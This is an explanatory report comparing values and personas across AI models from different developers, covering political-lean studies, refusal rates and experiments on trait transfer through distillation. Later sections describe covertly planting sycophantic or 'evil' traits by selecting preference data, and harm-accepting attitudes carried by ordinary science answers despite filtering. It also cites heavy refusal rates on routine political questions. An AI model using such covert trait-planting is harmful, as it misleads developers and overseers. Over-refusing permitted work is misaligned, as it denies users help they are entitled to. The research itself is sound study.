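# Why AI models from different developers share values: copying between models or independent selection

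## The question and the ideas it borrows from genetics

Large language models are programs that produce text, and they power chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Models from competing developers often lean the same way on political questions, refuse the same kinds of request and describe themselves in similar terms. They resemble one another partly in their values and partly in their personas. A value is any consideration that consistently influences how a model answers or acts when more than one response is acceptable. A persona is the character a model presents through its tone, its habits and how it describes itself. The cause of the resemblance is an open question. Traits may spread from one model to another because developers train models on text that other models wrote. Developers may instead arrive at the same traits separately because they face the same customers and use the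 same methods. Or every model may have absorbed the traits from the same human writing.

For The Washington Post's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, Schaul (2026) asked leading models more than two dozen political questions and limited their answers to 30 words. OpenAI's model and the one from the Chinese company DeepSeek both argued against the death penalty, which most Americans have supported for decades. Google's Gemini mostly gave both sides of the questions. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, the OpenAI and DeepSeek models were GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and they gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 and 70 percent of their answers, respectively.

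Those shares depend heavily on how the questions are asked. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* repeated the test on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. GPT-5.5's left-only share fell to 62 percent without the word limit and to 34 percent without any of the newspaper's formatting instructions. It fell to about 16 percent when the replication also dropped questions on which fewer than 30 percent of either party's supporters favour the answer assigned to their side. A milder lean remained after these changes, and under stricter scoring 73 percent of GPT-5.5's answers still showed some preference for the left-leaning side. The newspaper's format therefore exaggerated the one-sidedness, but there is still a lean to explain, and models from two companies on different continents seem to share it.

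### How developers make an assistant

A developer first trains a network on enormous amounts of text, adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until it is good at predicting what comes next. This produces a base model, which only continues text until post-training turns it into an assistant.

Most companies keep the details to themselves. The Allen Institute for AI published everything about its Olmo 3 models, including the data, so they make a convenient example. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), then "midtraining" on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, then a shorter stage on long documents. Post-training has three steps:

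- Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers.
- Preference tuning, in which it sees a better and a worse answer to the same prompt and shifts towards the better one.
- Reinforcement learning, in which it produces its own answers and a scoring procedure rewards the good ones.

The post-training data are tiny by comparison. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which followed the Olmo 3 recipe for the first two steps, used 2.1 million example answers and 150,000 preference pairs.

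*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers an explanation of how so little data can produce a settled character. It proposes that pretraining teaches a model to simulate the many characters found in human text, and that post-training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this account, much of what an assistant values was already available in the base model. Evidence on when models become alike points to both pretraining and post-training. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) found that base models already settle on the same few metaphors when prompted in the style of an assistant. *The One-Word Census* (2026), which collected one-word answers from 105 models, found that most of the shift towards the common answers happens during supervised fine-tuning.

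Another model's output can enter a model's training at nearly every stage. It enters pretraining without anyone choosing to include it, because models write a growing share of the web text on which later models train, as *The One-Word Census* points out. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning in midtraining, and their fine-tuning data contain synthetic examples with long chains of reasoning. A model can also write the answers that preference tuning compares, or judge them. For example, according to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026), Claude generates conversations, responses and rankings of responses, all of which the company can use to train future versions of Claude.

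Distillation is the training of one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Models linked by distillation or by inherited weights form a lineage. Resemblance within one company's lineage, such as between successive Claude models, is unsurprising. The disputed case is transfer, where a trait passes from one developer's model to another's through model-written text, labels or scores. A company might do this deliberately, or unknowingly by scraping a website full of a rival model's answers.

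### Hitchhiking and the selective sweep

Suppose values do transfer between models. A developer who trains on a rival model's solutions to programming problems wants the programming skill and probably has no interest in the rival model's political leanings. Genetics has a well-developed account of how an unwanted trait can be passed on along with a wanted one.

Genes sit in rows on chromosomes, and parents pass on long stretches of a chromosome together. In a hypothetical plant population with 10,000 copies of one chromosome, 5 percent of the copies carry a variant that makes the leaf hairs slightly longer. Hair length doesn't affect survival, so the variant is neutral. Then a mutation that protects against drought appears close to the long-hair variant on one of these chromosomes. Each copy of the drought variant leaves 10 percent more descendants per generation than its competitors, and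 after about two hundred generations every chromosome has it. All these copies descend from the original mutation, which had the long-hair variant beside it. If nothing separates the two variants, the long-hair variant also spreads from 5 to 100 percent of the chromosomes, even though it gives the plants no advantage.

A selective sweep is the rapid rise of the favoured variant, together with whatever is linked to it. A neighbouring variant that spreads because of this link is said to be hitchhiking, a term that *The classical hitchhiking model with continuous mutational pressure and purifying selection* credits to the geneticists John Maynard Smith and John Haigh.

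Recombination limits how far a neighbouring variant can spread with the favoured one. When a plant makes pollen or egg cells, it exchanges pieces between its two copies of each chromosome, so the drought variant can end up next to short hair. Let *N* be the number of chromosomes, *s* the advantage of the favoured variant (here 0.1) and *r* the chance per generation that recombination separates the two positions. By the end of the sweep, a fraction of roughly *N*^(−*r*/*s*) of the chromosomes still has the favoured variant's original neighbour, and the rest have the population's ordinary mix. Long hair finishes at about 92 percent when *r* is 0.001, 43 percent when it is 0.01, and only 6 percent, barely above its starting point, when it is 0.05. The outcome depends on the ratio of recombination to selection. A fast sweep leaves little time for separation, and a distant neighbour separates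 easily, so a sweep normally affects only a short stretch of chromosome. In the extreme case of bacteria, one sweep can wipe out variation along an entire chromosome if there is no recombination.

A hitchhiking variant can be harmful. *Indirect Evolution of Hybrid Lethality Due to Linkage with Selected Locus* studied monkeyflowers at a copper mine, where a variant that kills hybrid offspring became common because it lies next to a gene that conditions at the mine favoured. *Evidence for Hitchhiking of Deleterious Mutations within the Human Genome* simulated sweeps and found that, at intermediate rates of recombination, a sweep pushes more harmful variants to high frequency.

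In language models, the capability corresponds to the drought variant and the value to leaf hair. Recombination corresponds to anything that lets a developer copy one without the other, such as filtering the teacher's answers, rewriting them, mixing several teachers or retraining the student's values afterwards. A company that builds on another's released weights is more like the bacterium, because it inherits everything at once, at least to begin with. The comparison is weakest when it comes to predicting which traits will be inherited together. Geneticists can use a chromosome map to see which variants are neighbours, but nobody has such a map for a model, so it is hard to say beforehand whether a political leaning will be copied along with a talent for programming.

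### Convergent evolution

Similar traits can also appear without hitchhiking or contact. In *What can be learned by scanning the genome for molecular convergence*, Fraser and Whiting (2019) define convergent evolution as independent lineages evolving similar traits in response to similar pressures. For instance, mice on dark soil evolve darker fur.

That definition leaves open where the genetic variant came from, and Fraser and Whiting distinguish three sources. New mutations may arise separately in each population. Selection may act in each population on old variation inherited from a common ancestor. Or migrants may bring the variant from one population to another, where selection favours it. Fraser and Whiting use "convergence" for all three, though many biologists think of it mainly as separate mutation.

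These correspond fairly well to the explanations proposed for language models. Migration corresponds to transfer between developers, separate mutation to developers arriving at a trait on their own, and inherited variation to the common stock of human text. Fraser and Whiting add that selection has to be stronger to establish a new, rare mutation than a variant that is already fairly common. If the same holds for models, and every base model already contains much the same helpful, educated, mildly progressive character, then quite weak pressure from each company could bring out that character in all of them. This would be "convergent selection", in which similar pressures favour the same trait separately in several lineages, but acting on a character the base models already share.

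Telling these routes apart can be difficult even with complete genomes. Around 2003, a variant that erases the wing structures males use to sing appeared among field crickets on the Hawaiian island of Kauai. Silence hid the males from a parasitic fly that hunts by sound, and silent males went from none to over 95 percent of males in 20 to 30 generations. They turned up on Oahu two years after they appeared on Kauai, and on the Big Island after five. *Rapid parallel adaptation despite gene flow in silent crickets* (Zhang, Rayner and colleagues, 2021) compared 70 genomes and traced silence to different locations in the genome on the three islands, with no sign that the variant itself had moved between them. It found this despite extensive, continuing gene flow between the islands, which makes migration look like the obvious explanation. The wings also differ visibly. Most silent males on Oahu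 keep a remnant of the ridge that makes the sound, which those on the other two islands have usually lost.

The crickets show why timing and access alone are not enough to infer transfer between models. If one company's assistant shows a trait, and a year later so does the assistant of a rival that had access to the first one's outputs, transfer is possible but not established. Geneticists test for transfer statistically by examining the DNA surrounding the favoured gene.

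### Origin and cause are separate questions

"Copying or independent selection" combines two questions. The first, about origin, is whether the trait passed from model to model or arose several times. The second, about cause, is whether people favoured the trait for itself or something else carried it along. A developer can both copy a trait and select it, so the answers can combine in four ways.

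| | People favoured the trait | Something else carried the trait |
|---|---|---|
| **It passed between models** | A company trains on a rival's balanced answers because users like them | A company trains on a rival's code and picks up its political leanings |
| **It arose separately** | Several companies each train for political balance | Similar training leads several models into the same errors |

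Hitchhiking, in its full form, describes a value that is both copied and carried. Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, may be an example. Musk promotes it as "anti-woke", yet in the Post's test it gave wholly left-leaning answers more often than wholly right-leaning ones. The Decoder suggests that Grok probably trained on the same data as other chatbots, or even on their outputs. Only training on their outputs would be copying, and the article offers no evidence to distinguish the two.

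Political balance is an example of a trait that a company might copy because people like it. In the study whose questions the Post borrowed, 10,000 Americans rated chatbot answers and preferred neutral ones, even to answers that matched their own party. A company that read this could collect Gemini's even-handed answers and train its own model on them. In this hypothetical case the company would have chosen the trait deliberately, so evidence of copying would not by itself show that a trait arose by accident.

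The same preference could just as well push each company towards balance independently. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all told Schaul in separate statements that they aim for balance. They share a customer base and, since President Trump's executive order demanding "neutral, nonpartisan tools", a political reason to pursue it. Their models have achieved it to very different degrees, so the companies have plainly arrived at the same aim separately, but not at the same result. Commercial motives may affect other traits in the same way. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) acknowledges that a commercial incentive might affect which dispositions the company brings out in Claude.

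In the remaining case, models develop the same trait separately although no developer wants it. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions and found that their errors correlate at 0.74 to 0.82, meaning that the models tend to be wrong on the same questions in the same direction. No company trains for wrong forecasts, and the possible reasons the study lists include overlapping training data, similar training from human feedback and similar architecture. Values could arise in the same way as these errors. For example, *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* suggests that training a model to avoid bigotry also makes it wary of ordinary conservative positions, because bigotry and those positions occur together in online text. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer call this hitchhiking as well in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*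 (2026), where they apply the term to traits that increase during a single model's reinforcement learning without being rewarded.

The grid sorts explanations, but nobody has counted how many shared traits belong in each box. One trait may belong in several boxes if human text made a leaning available, feedback training strengthened it and distillation then spread it further. Human text is also hard to place in the rows. Origin here refers to whether a trait passed between models, so a leaning that two models learned from the same books and websites counts as arising separately, even though it came from the same source.

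The explanation matters in practice because each one calls for a different remedy. If values spread from a few influential models, correcting one of them would gradually correct the models trained on its outputs, and its flaws would spread to them too. If companies select the same values because the same customers and regulators reward them, changing one model would not change the others, and the incentives would have to change. If the shared values are an unwanted by-product of common training methods, they would probably persist despite both remedies until developers changed the methods or the data.

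## What models from different developers have in common

### Political leaning in questionnaires and role-play

Models from different developers agree most closely when researchers ask about policy in general terms. The broadest recent comparison uses Smartvote, a Swiss website that matches voters with candidates by asking both the same 75 policy questions. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave the questionnaire to 72 models, kept the 66 that answered enough questions, and compared them with 184 members of the Swiss National Council.

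All 66 models fell within a narrow region to the left of the parliament's average, and their agreement with the parties generally declined from left to right. The models also resembled one another more than party colleagues do. Among 19 leading models, the average agreement between two models was 92.3 percent, compared with 88.6 percent between two politicians from the same party. Neither the developer's country nor whether it had released the model's weights made a detectable difference. However, Barmettler excluded four models that refused more than a quarter of the questions, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused 84 percent. The comparison therefore leaves out some of the most distinctive behaviour.

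Role-play tests give similar results. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) put eight models through 20 scenarios on subjects such as a union drive at work or fairness in school sport, each with four stages of growing pressure to choose a side. Three models then judged the answers on ten traits, five typical of liberals (such as egalitarianism) and five typical of conservatives (such as deference to authority). The combined score runs from −100, fully conservative, to +100, fully liberal. Seven of the eight models averaged between +25 and +39. Grok averaged −7.8, but its scores varied so much between scenarios that this average is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Two of the eight are versions of Alibaba's Qwen, so six of the seven developers tested had left-leaning models.

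Khetan and Khetan's judges gave a deliberately balanced answer a score of +15.5, so zero is not quite neutral on this scale. Relative to that score, Claude, at +24.8, leans left by only about nine points, and Grok leans right by more than twenty. This correction is rough because it relies on a single balanced answer, but it suggests that the raw scores overstate how far left the models lean. The models' agreement with one another doesn't depend on where zero is. On most traits, the standard deviation of their scores was only about one point out of 20. The main exception was moral certainty, where Grok scored 17.9 and Claude 10.0.

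### Writing tasks

People ask chatbots to write things more often than they give them questionnaires. *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) combines 1,000 writing requests from real users with 212 political issues, producing prompts such as "write a blog about AI regulation". In November 2024, the researchers tested eight models from the Llama, Qwen, OLMo and GPT families. A classifier sorted the texts by whether they supported the issue, opposed it or gave a balanced view.

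The models took nearly the same stances. Röttger and colleagues compared them by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two models produce the same mix of stances and 1 when the mixes don't overlap at all. The least similar pair averaged 0.02 across the issues. Some of this agreement is unsurprising, since 25 of the issues, such as domestic violence and white supremacy, were uncontested, but most were contested. On the 20 issues for which the researchers also had data on American voters, the models were on average about 0.3 away from Democratic voters and 0.8 away from Republican voters, on a scale from −1 (all opposed) to +1 (all in favour). The models differed most clearly on Chinese politics, where Qwen took different stances from the rest.

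Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, adapted this method to Sweden's September 2026 election. They combined 107 policy proposals, most of them from Swedish voter-advice websites, with 77 writing tasks. Each prompt had a neutral version, one asking for support and one for opposition. Six models wrote a total of 148,302 texts in Swedish. The table covers the neutral prompts. A proposal counts as "balanced" or "wholly supportive" for a model if at least half of the model's texts on it fit that label. The correlation measures how similarly two models rank the proposals from least to most supported.

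| Model | Balanced proposals (of 107) | Wholly supportive proposals (of 107) | Average correlation with the other five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31 | 21 | 0.82 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 11 | 38 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43 | 27 | 0.82 |
| Mistral Large | 22 | 31 | 0.79 |
| GPT Chat Latest | 77 | 2 | 0.77 |
| Grok 4.3 | 9 | 50 | 0.63 |

The models rank the proposals in much the same order, though Grok's ranking is less similar to the others. They differ greatly in how readily they take a side. GPT usually wrote a balanced text, while Grok and DeepSeek seldom did.

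Chalmers University of Technology announced the results under the title *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), but the data support that reading only weakly. The voter-advice websites code each party's position on a proposal as −2, −1, +1 or +2, so a model with no position, scoring 0 throughout, would be between 1 and 2 points from every party. The actual distances ranged from 1.45 to 1.92. The Social Democrats were nearest to all six models, but no model was significantly closer to one party than to another after correction for the number of comparisons. Distances like these could mean that the models hold moderate positions or that they hold almost none.

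The models also seem to tend to support whatever the prompt proposes. Apart from Grok, they wrote in favour of both introducing a third legal gender (+0.83 on average) and repealing the Gender Recognition Act (+0.79). They even wrote in favour of prison sentences for children (+0.6). No model wrote mostly critical texts about any of the 107 proposals unless asked to. This looks more like a tendency to argue for what the user proposes than a political programme, and some of the correlation between models may reflect that shared tendency.

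### Real votes

In the second test, Barmettler asked nine leading models to vote yes or no in 48 Swiss referendums held between 2021 and 2026. In the main version, the models read only the summary from the government booklet. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused almost every time, which left eight models.

The models' left lean on the questionnaire disappeared on the referendums. They had agreed slightly more with the Social Democrats than with Die Mitte, a centrist party, by 4 percentage points, but on the referendums they agreed more with Die Mitte, by 22 points. A model's position on the questionnaire did not predict which side it would favour in the referendums.

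Much of the resemblance between the models also disappeared. Grok approved 3 of the 48 proposals, Mistral 8 and Llama 31, so Grok and Llama must have voted differently on at least 28. Grok and Mistral rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates, which Barmettler interprets as an aversion to change. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in German, French, Italian and Romansh on 98 percent of the votes, but Mistral did so on only half.

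Barmettler's preferred explanation is that the questionnaire covers principles, whereas a referendum presents a specific bill with costs. Left-wing parties recommend change more often, so a model that supports change less when the costs are stated will agree with them less, without becoming more right-wing. This is plausible but unproven, because the referendums also covered different questions and allowed two answers instead of four. Some models may also have memorized the results, although those with known release dates matched the public's choice about as often on votes held after their release as on earlier ones.

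### How much the test contributes

The choice of test can reverse a comparison between developers. In the Washington Post's test, GPT-5.5 was the most one-sided model and Gemini 3.1 Pro the most balanced, presenting both sides in 93 percent of its answers. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning arguments in 43 percent of answers and Grok 4.3 in 40 percent. In the Swedish study, GPT was the most balanced. The tests differ in model versions, language and questions, but the newspaper's restrictive format probably accounts for part of the reversal. Gemini 3.1 Pro presents both sides when the format allows it and refuses when it must answer yes or no. A reluctance to choose sides would explain both behaviors, so the model is more consistent than it seems.

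In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) gave eight Gemma and Qwen models the Political Compass, a 62-item quiz that places people on an economic and a social axis. They tested the models in 14 languages, sampling 300 combinations of wording, language, answer format and other conditions for each model. Most models leaned left and libertarian on average, but the instructions, language and answer format all shifted the results considerably. They also found that a model answering at random scores at the centre, so a score near there is not evidence of moderate views.

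A model's choices also depend on the task in which a question appears. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to choose between pairs of countries or outcomes, either with no context or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. Changing the task altered the choices far more than rewording the prompt did. The models' broad priorities persisted, but the rates at which a model would trade one outcome for another typically changed by a factor of about 2.5.

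Compared with its own average, each of the five models ranked poorer countries higher when writing a video script and richer countries higher when it had no context. Models from the United States, France and China therefore share some preferences and some of the ways those preferences change.

### Refusals

All the models refuse some requests, including some of the same ones. Each of the eight models that Röttger and colleagues tested refused most requests for approving texts on between 5 and 24 of the 212 issues, and most requests for critical texts on at most 4. The refused issues presumably include many of those about crime and hateful ideologies.

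Beyond such cases, refusal varies a great deal, both between developers and with the material a model is given, so a single refusal rate per developer is not very informative. In the Swedish study, Bruinsma and colleagues found that DeepSeek refused 2.9 percent of requests, Claude 0.9 percent and Mistral 0.1 percent. In the referendum test, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98 percent of the time after reading a short summary in German but only 13 percent after reading the whole booklet. Grok showed the opposite pattern, refusing at least half the time in French when given more than the summary but rarely when given the summary alone.

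Refusals also distort measurements of other values. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* examined a test built by Jifan Zhang and others in 2025, with 43,960 user queries that each set two values against each other. Claude 4 Opus wrote sample answers to each query, ranging from strong opposition to strong support for each value, and a judge model used them as a guide for scoring other models' responses. A Bradley–Terry model then ranks the values by giving each value *i* a score *s*ᵢ such that the chance of *i* winning against *j* is e^(*s*ᵢ) / (e^(*s*ᵢ) + e^(*s*ⱼ)).

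Refusing is often the strongest way to express a value. If a query involves copying someone's work, for example, the answer that most favours intellectual property rights may be a refusal. A model that refuses readily for any reason will therefore score highly on intellectual property, age-appropriateness and every other value of this kind. To measure this effect, the study gave each of 265 values a refusal score, which was the share of refusals among the model answers that most supported that value. It then correlated these scores with the value rankings of 12 leading models. The correlation was strongly positive for Claude models and strongly negative for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.

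Much of a model's apparent profile across 265 values may therefore reflect one general tendency. Two models can appear to share dozens of values when they share only caution, or to have opposite values because one refuses more. The finding is also evidence against models across the industry sharing one safety persona, since the ranking that refusal raises in Claude is lowered in Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.

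To remove the confound, the study rebuilt the test using only queries that Claude 3.7 Sonnet does not refuse and model answers that contain no refusals. The new rankings still correlated with the old refusal scores, though less directly. A model that favours one cautious value tends to favour others, even when there is nothing to refuse. The new test therefore removes refusals but not the general caution that accompanies them, and it is unclear whether that caution is a confound to remove or a real value that models hold to different degrees.

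The same study traced how values change during training, using the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3. The base model tended to comply with harmful requests. Fine-tuning it into an assistant, partly on examples written for safety, raised values such as sensitivity to trauma. Preference tuning then lowered them, and the finished model gave safety little priority. Reinforcement learning changed little, perhaps because it rewarded only answers that a program could check. If one stage can undo the caution that an earlier stage added, developers with similar starting points could easily end up with different refusal habits without intending to.

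### Personas

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) compared personas inside Google's Gemma 2, Alibaba's Qwen 3 and Meta's Llama 3.3. They had each model play 275 characters, from consultant to ghost, and collected 1,200 answers per character. For each character, they averaged the model's internal activity while it wrote the answers. They then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which these averages varied most between characters.

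In all three models, the main direction runs from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to professional ones, such as reviewers and consultants. The models' ordinary assistant persona lies close to the professional end. Internal activity isn't directly comparable between models, so Lu and colleagues compared the characters' positions along each direction. On the main direction, these positions correlated above 0.92 for every pair of models. On the second, Qwen and Llama correlated at 0.89, but both correlated below 0.61 with Gemma. On the third, Qwen and Llama correlated at 0.56, and Gemma's direction was almost unrelated to theirs.

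This is strong evidence that the models organise characters similarly, but weaker evidence that they share a persona, because any product trained to answer questions would probably resemble a consultant more than a ghost. The traits closest to each assistant also differed. Gemma's were calm and methodical, Qwen's pensive and educational, and Llama's patient and diplomatic. Gemma's base model produced nearly the same directions as its assistant version, although Lu and colleagues tested the base model on text that the assistant version had written.

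Personality questionnaires also suggest that models are broadly alike but differ in detail. *PTCBENCH* (2026) found that models have a stable default personality, with low neuroticism in every model tested. That result is weak evidence, because no company would sell an anxious assistant and almost any polite, steady character would score low on neuroticism. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) measured 40 traits across successive models from the same companies. Averaged across traits, the largest difference between any two versions was 0.26 among three ChatGPT models and 0.13 in both the Gemini and Claude families. A persona can evidently change quite a lot within one company's products.

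### Which similarities are robust

The most robust similarity is that models give left-of-centre answers to abstract policy questions. This pattern appears in questionnaires, role-play and English writing tasks, among developers in several countries, and it has not clearly faded. Barmettler compared 12 pairs of older and newer models and found that six had moved in each direction, although a modest trend could easily go undetected in so few pairs. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* tested seven chatbots with political quizzes and found that all but Grok had changed little in response to the shift in Washington politics. Models also rank issues similarly and share a professional, even-tempered manner, but these similarities were found in fewer models or with measures that almost any assistant would satisfy.

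The test affects how strongly models lean and whether they still lean when making a concrete decision. Much of the apparent agreement on safety-related values also depends on the test, because of the refusal confound. Other studies have found that models share wording and mistakes, which are separate from the values discussed here.

Models from different developers seem to have become less alike in how often they take sides. The two writing studies can be roughly compared because both counted the issues on which at least half of a model's texts were balanced. In November 2024, the share of such issues ranged from 26 to 36 percent across the eight models. In summer 2026, it ranged from 8 percent for Grok to 72 percent for GPT. Some of the wider range must come from differences in issues and language, and from the addition of developers, including xAI, that the earlier study left out. But OpenAI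 appears in both studies, and its share rose from 33 to 72 percent, while DeepSeek and Mistral were at 10 and 21 percent in the later study. Their models still ranked the issues in broadly the same order.

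## The case that values spread from one model to others

The most direct explanation for shared values is that models learned them from one another. The strongest version of this explanation rests on two claims, that model-written material reaches rival developers in large quantities and that this material carries values even when it is about something else, such as chemistry or arithmetic. If both are true, a company that wants only a rival's skill will also get some of the rival's values. Experiments in 2026 greatly strengthened the case for the second claim.

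### How one model's output reaches another developer

Values can spread most directly through deliberate distillation. DeepSeek openly fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 800,000 samples generated by its own model R1. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) found that similar opening sentences of reasoning led both fine-tuned models to refuse or comply with a harmful request, possibly because both had inherited the pattern from R1.

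Distillation against a rival's wishes is harder to document. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Both sides were arguing about capability, so any values copied along with it would have been a side effect.

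A developer can also train on a rival model's output unintentionally, by using text from the web. In the essay *the void* (2025), the blogger nostalgebraist traces the assistant character to a 2021 Anthropic paper. The researchers wrote sample conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless AI and had a base model continue them. No such assistant existed yet, so they largely invented the character. ChatGPT then made a version of it famous, and its transcripts and what people wrote about it became training text for later models.

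The persona selection model of Marks and colleagues suggests why chatbot answers in the training text could matter so much. If post-training only draws out a character that the base model has already learned, then the characters in the training text limit what a developer is likely to get. Before 2022, those characters included fictional robots and human experts. Now they also include many real chatbots answering questions. A developer who asks for "a helpful AI assistant" may therefore get something close to those chatbots, even if it has never deliberately bought or scraped a rival's answers. This is an inference from the theory, and it is hard to test because the web also contains the human writing from which those chatbots learned.

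The remaining route needs no model-written text at all. A model can pass on a trait merely by choosing which human or machine answers another model learns from. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, demonstrated this with a technique called logit-linear selection. They started from an existing collection of 740,000 preference pairs. A small Olmo model scored every pair twice, once normally and once under an instruction to be extremely sycophantic. For a prompt *p*, preferred answer *r*⁺, rejected answer *r*⁻ and instruction *s*, the score is

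*w* = [log π(*r*⁺ | *p*, *s*) − log π(*r*⁻ | *p*, *s*)] − [log π(*r*⁺ | *p*) − log π(*r*⁻ | *p*)],

where π is the probability the model gives an answer. A high score means that the instruction makes the preferred answer look better by comparison. Hu and colleagues kept the 25,000 pairs with the highest scores, after adjusting for length, and used them for preference tuning. The selected data made student models more sycophantic than a random selection did, including students unrelated to the model that did the scoring. A second instruction, to be an evil AI, worked in the same way.

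This was a deliberate attempt to plant a trait, and it kept only about 3 percent of the pairs. An ordinary judge model ranks answers for quality and discards far fewer of them, so its preferences should have a weaker effect. But developers use judge models at every stage of post-training, and no one could tell from the text of the selected answers that a judge's preferences had shaped the selection.

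### An attitude to harm carried by science answers

Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, tested whether values transfer along with capability under conditions close to ordinary distillation. They trained two opposed versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B on the same 22 short scenarios, each of which stops at a decision. One version learned to continue by accepting a risk of harm to people, and the other by avoiding it.

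On ManagerBench, a test in which a model running an operation has to choose between its objective and people's safety, the original model avoided harm in 50.6 percent of cases, the harm-accepting version in 24.9 percent and the harm-avoiding version in 56.3 percent. Neither version differed significantly from the original in general knowledge, instruction following or how often it complied with harmful requests. The two versions, which served as teachers, were therefore equally capable but differed in how they handled harm.

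Both teachers and the original model then answered science and mathematics questions from a pool of 16,364. Tang and Yen kept a question only if all three had answered it correctly at least once, and took one correct answer from each. The three resulting sets of training data had the same questions and only correct answers, with no harmful requests or refusals.

The students were Ministral-8B from the French company Mistral, Granite-4.1-8B from IBM, and Qwen2.5-7B, which has the same developer as the teachers but a different base model. All three got better at science questions, as intended, but also moved towards their teacher's attitude to harm. Qwen2.5 avoided harm in 58.7 percent of cases after learning from the harm-avoiding teacher and in 31.0 percent after learning from the harm-accepting one, a gap of 27.7 percentage points. Granite's gap was 23.5 points. The teachers themselves were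 31.4 points apart, so these two students reproduced most of the difference from science answers alone. Ministral showed a smaller gap in the same direction. For all three students, the version taught by the original model fell in between.

The harm-avoiding students also became less willing to take the practical option in control scenarios, where only property was at risk. They seem to have acquired some general caution, not only an aversion to harm. Similarly, in the comparison of leading models described earlier, the caution behind refusals raised several apparently separate values.

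The attitude is hard to find by reading the answers. To locate it, Tang and Yen gave both teachers the text preceding each token in an answer and recorded what each teacher would write next. They call a token a divergence token if the teacher that wrote the answer would produce it at that point and the other teacher would produce a different one. About 2 percent of tokens qualify. They are mostly ordinary words such as "how", "rather" and "outcome", and the same word may count in one sentence and not in another. Tang and Yen then retrained the students while ignoring the divergence tokens, and compared them with students retrained while ignoring the same number of random tokens.

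| Student | Gap with all positions | Gap without random positions | Gap without divergence tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.72 | 27.10 | 19.61 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 23.48 | 26.10 | 9.50 |

Compared with dropping random tokens, dropping the divergence tokens removed 28 percent of Qwen2.5's gap and 64 percent of Granite's. Accuracy on new science questions did not change significantly. A small share of the text therefore transmits much of the attitude but little of the skill, so a developer could in principle separate the two. But finding the divergence tokens required a second teacher with the opposite attitude, which a company distilling a rival's model wouldn't have.

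### How hard it is to separate the value from the skill

*Imprinting* also tested three of the developer's counterparts to recombination: filtering, rewriting and retraining. The link between value and skill proved hard to break.

The large gaps remained when Tang and Yen kept only correct answers on harmless subjects, as a careful developer might. They also had each untrained student model paraphrase the teachers' answers, then trained new students on the paraphrases. In every combination, the student of the harm-avoiding teacher still avoided harm more often than the student of the harm-accepting one.

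The rewriting also had an unexpected effect that may be more relevant to real companies. A Qwen2.5 student's harm avoidance fell 14.5 points from its starting level when Ministral had paraphrased the unmodified teacher's answers, and rose 18.6 points when Granite had. Both rewriters were ordinary released models with no special attitude to harm added for the experiment, yet the choice between them changed the student's score by 33 points. It is unclear whether the student picked up the rewriter's own attitude or reacted to something else in its style, but large side effects evidently don't require artificially extreme teachers.

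Retraining worked better, but the results depended on the method. General preference tuning for safety raised harm avoidance in the Granite student of the harm-accepting teacher from 28.1 to 65.5 percent, well above where the student of the original teacher had started. The same tuning raised that second student to 72.5 percent, which left a difference of 7 points, down from about 17. For Qwen2.5, the difference shrank only from 14.6 to 12.8 points. Supervised fine-tuning on safety examples lowered harm avoidance to below 8 percent in every student. Heavy preference tuning for a developer's own idea of safety can therefore outweigh an inherited attitude without fully removing it.

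The attitude also spread in another version of the experiment, where the students wrote their own answers and the teacher only scored them, giving the probability it assigned to each token. Students scored by the harm-avoiding teacher avoided harm more often than those scored by the harm-accepting teacher, by 7.4 points for Qwen2.5 and 9.1 for Granite.

The effect was much weaker when Tang and Yen repeated the experiment with teachers made from Mistral-Small-3.2-24B. Ministral kept the expected order with smaller differences, Qwen2.5 kept it only in part, and Granite's three versions hardly differed. The cause is unknown. Because only one of the two teacher families transmitted the attitude reliably, it would be unwise to assume that any given pair of commercial models behaves like the Qwen pairs.

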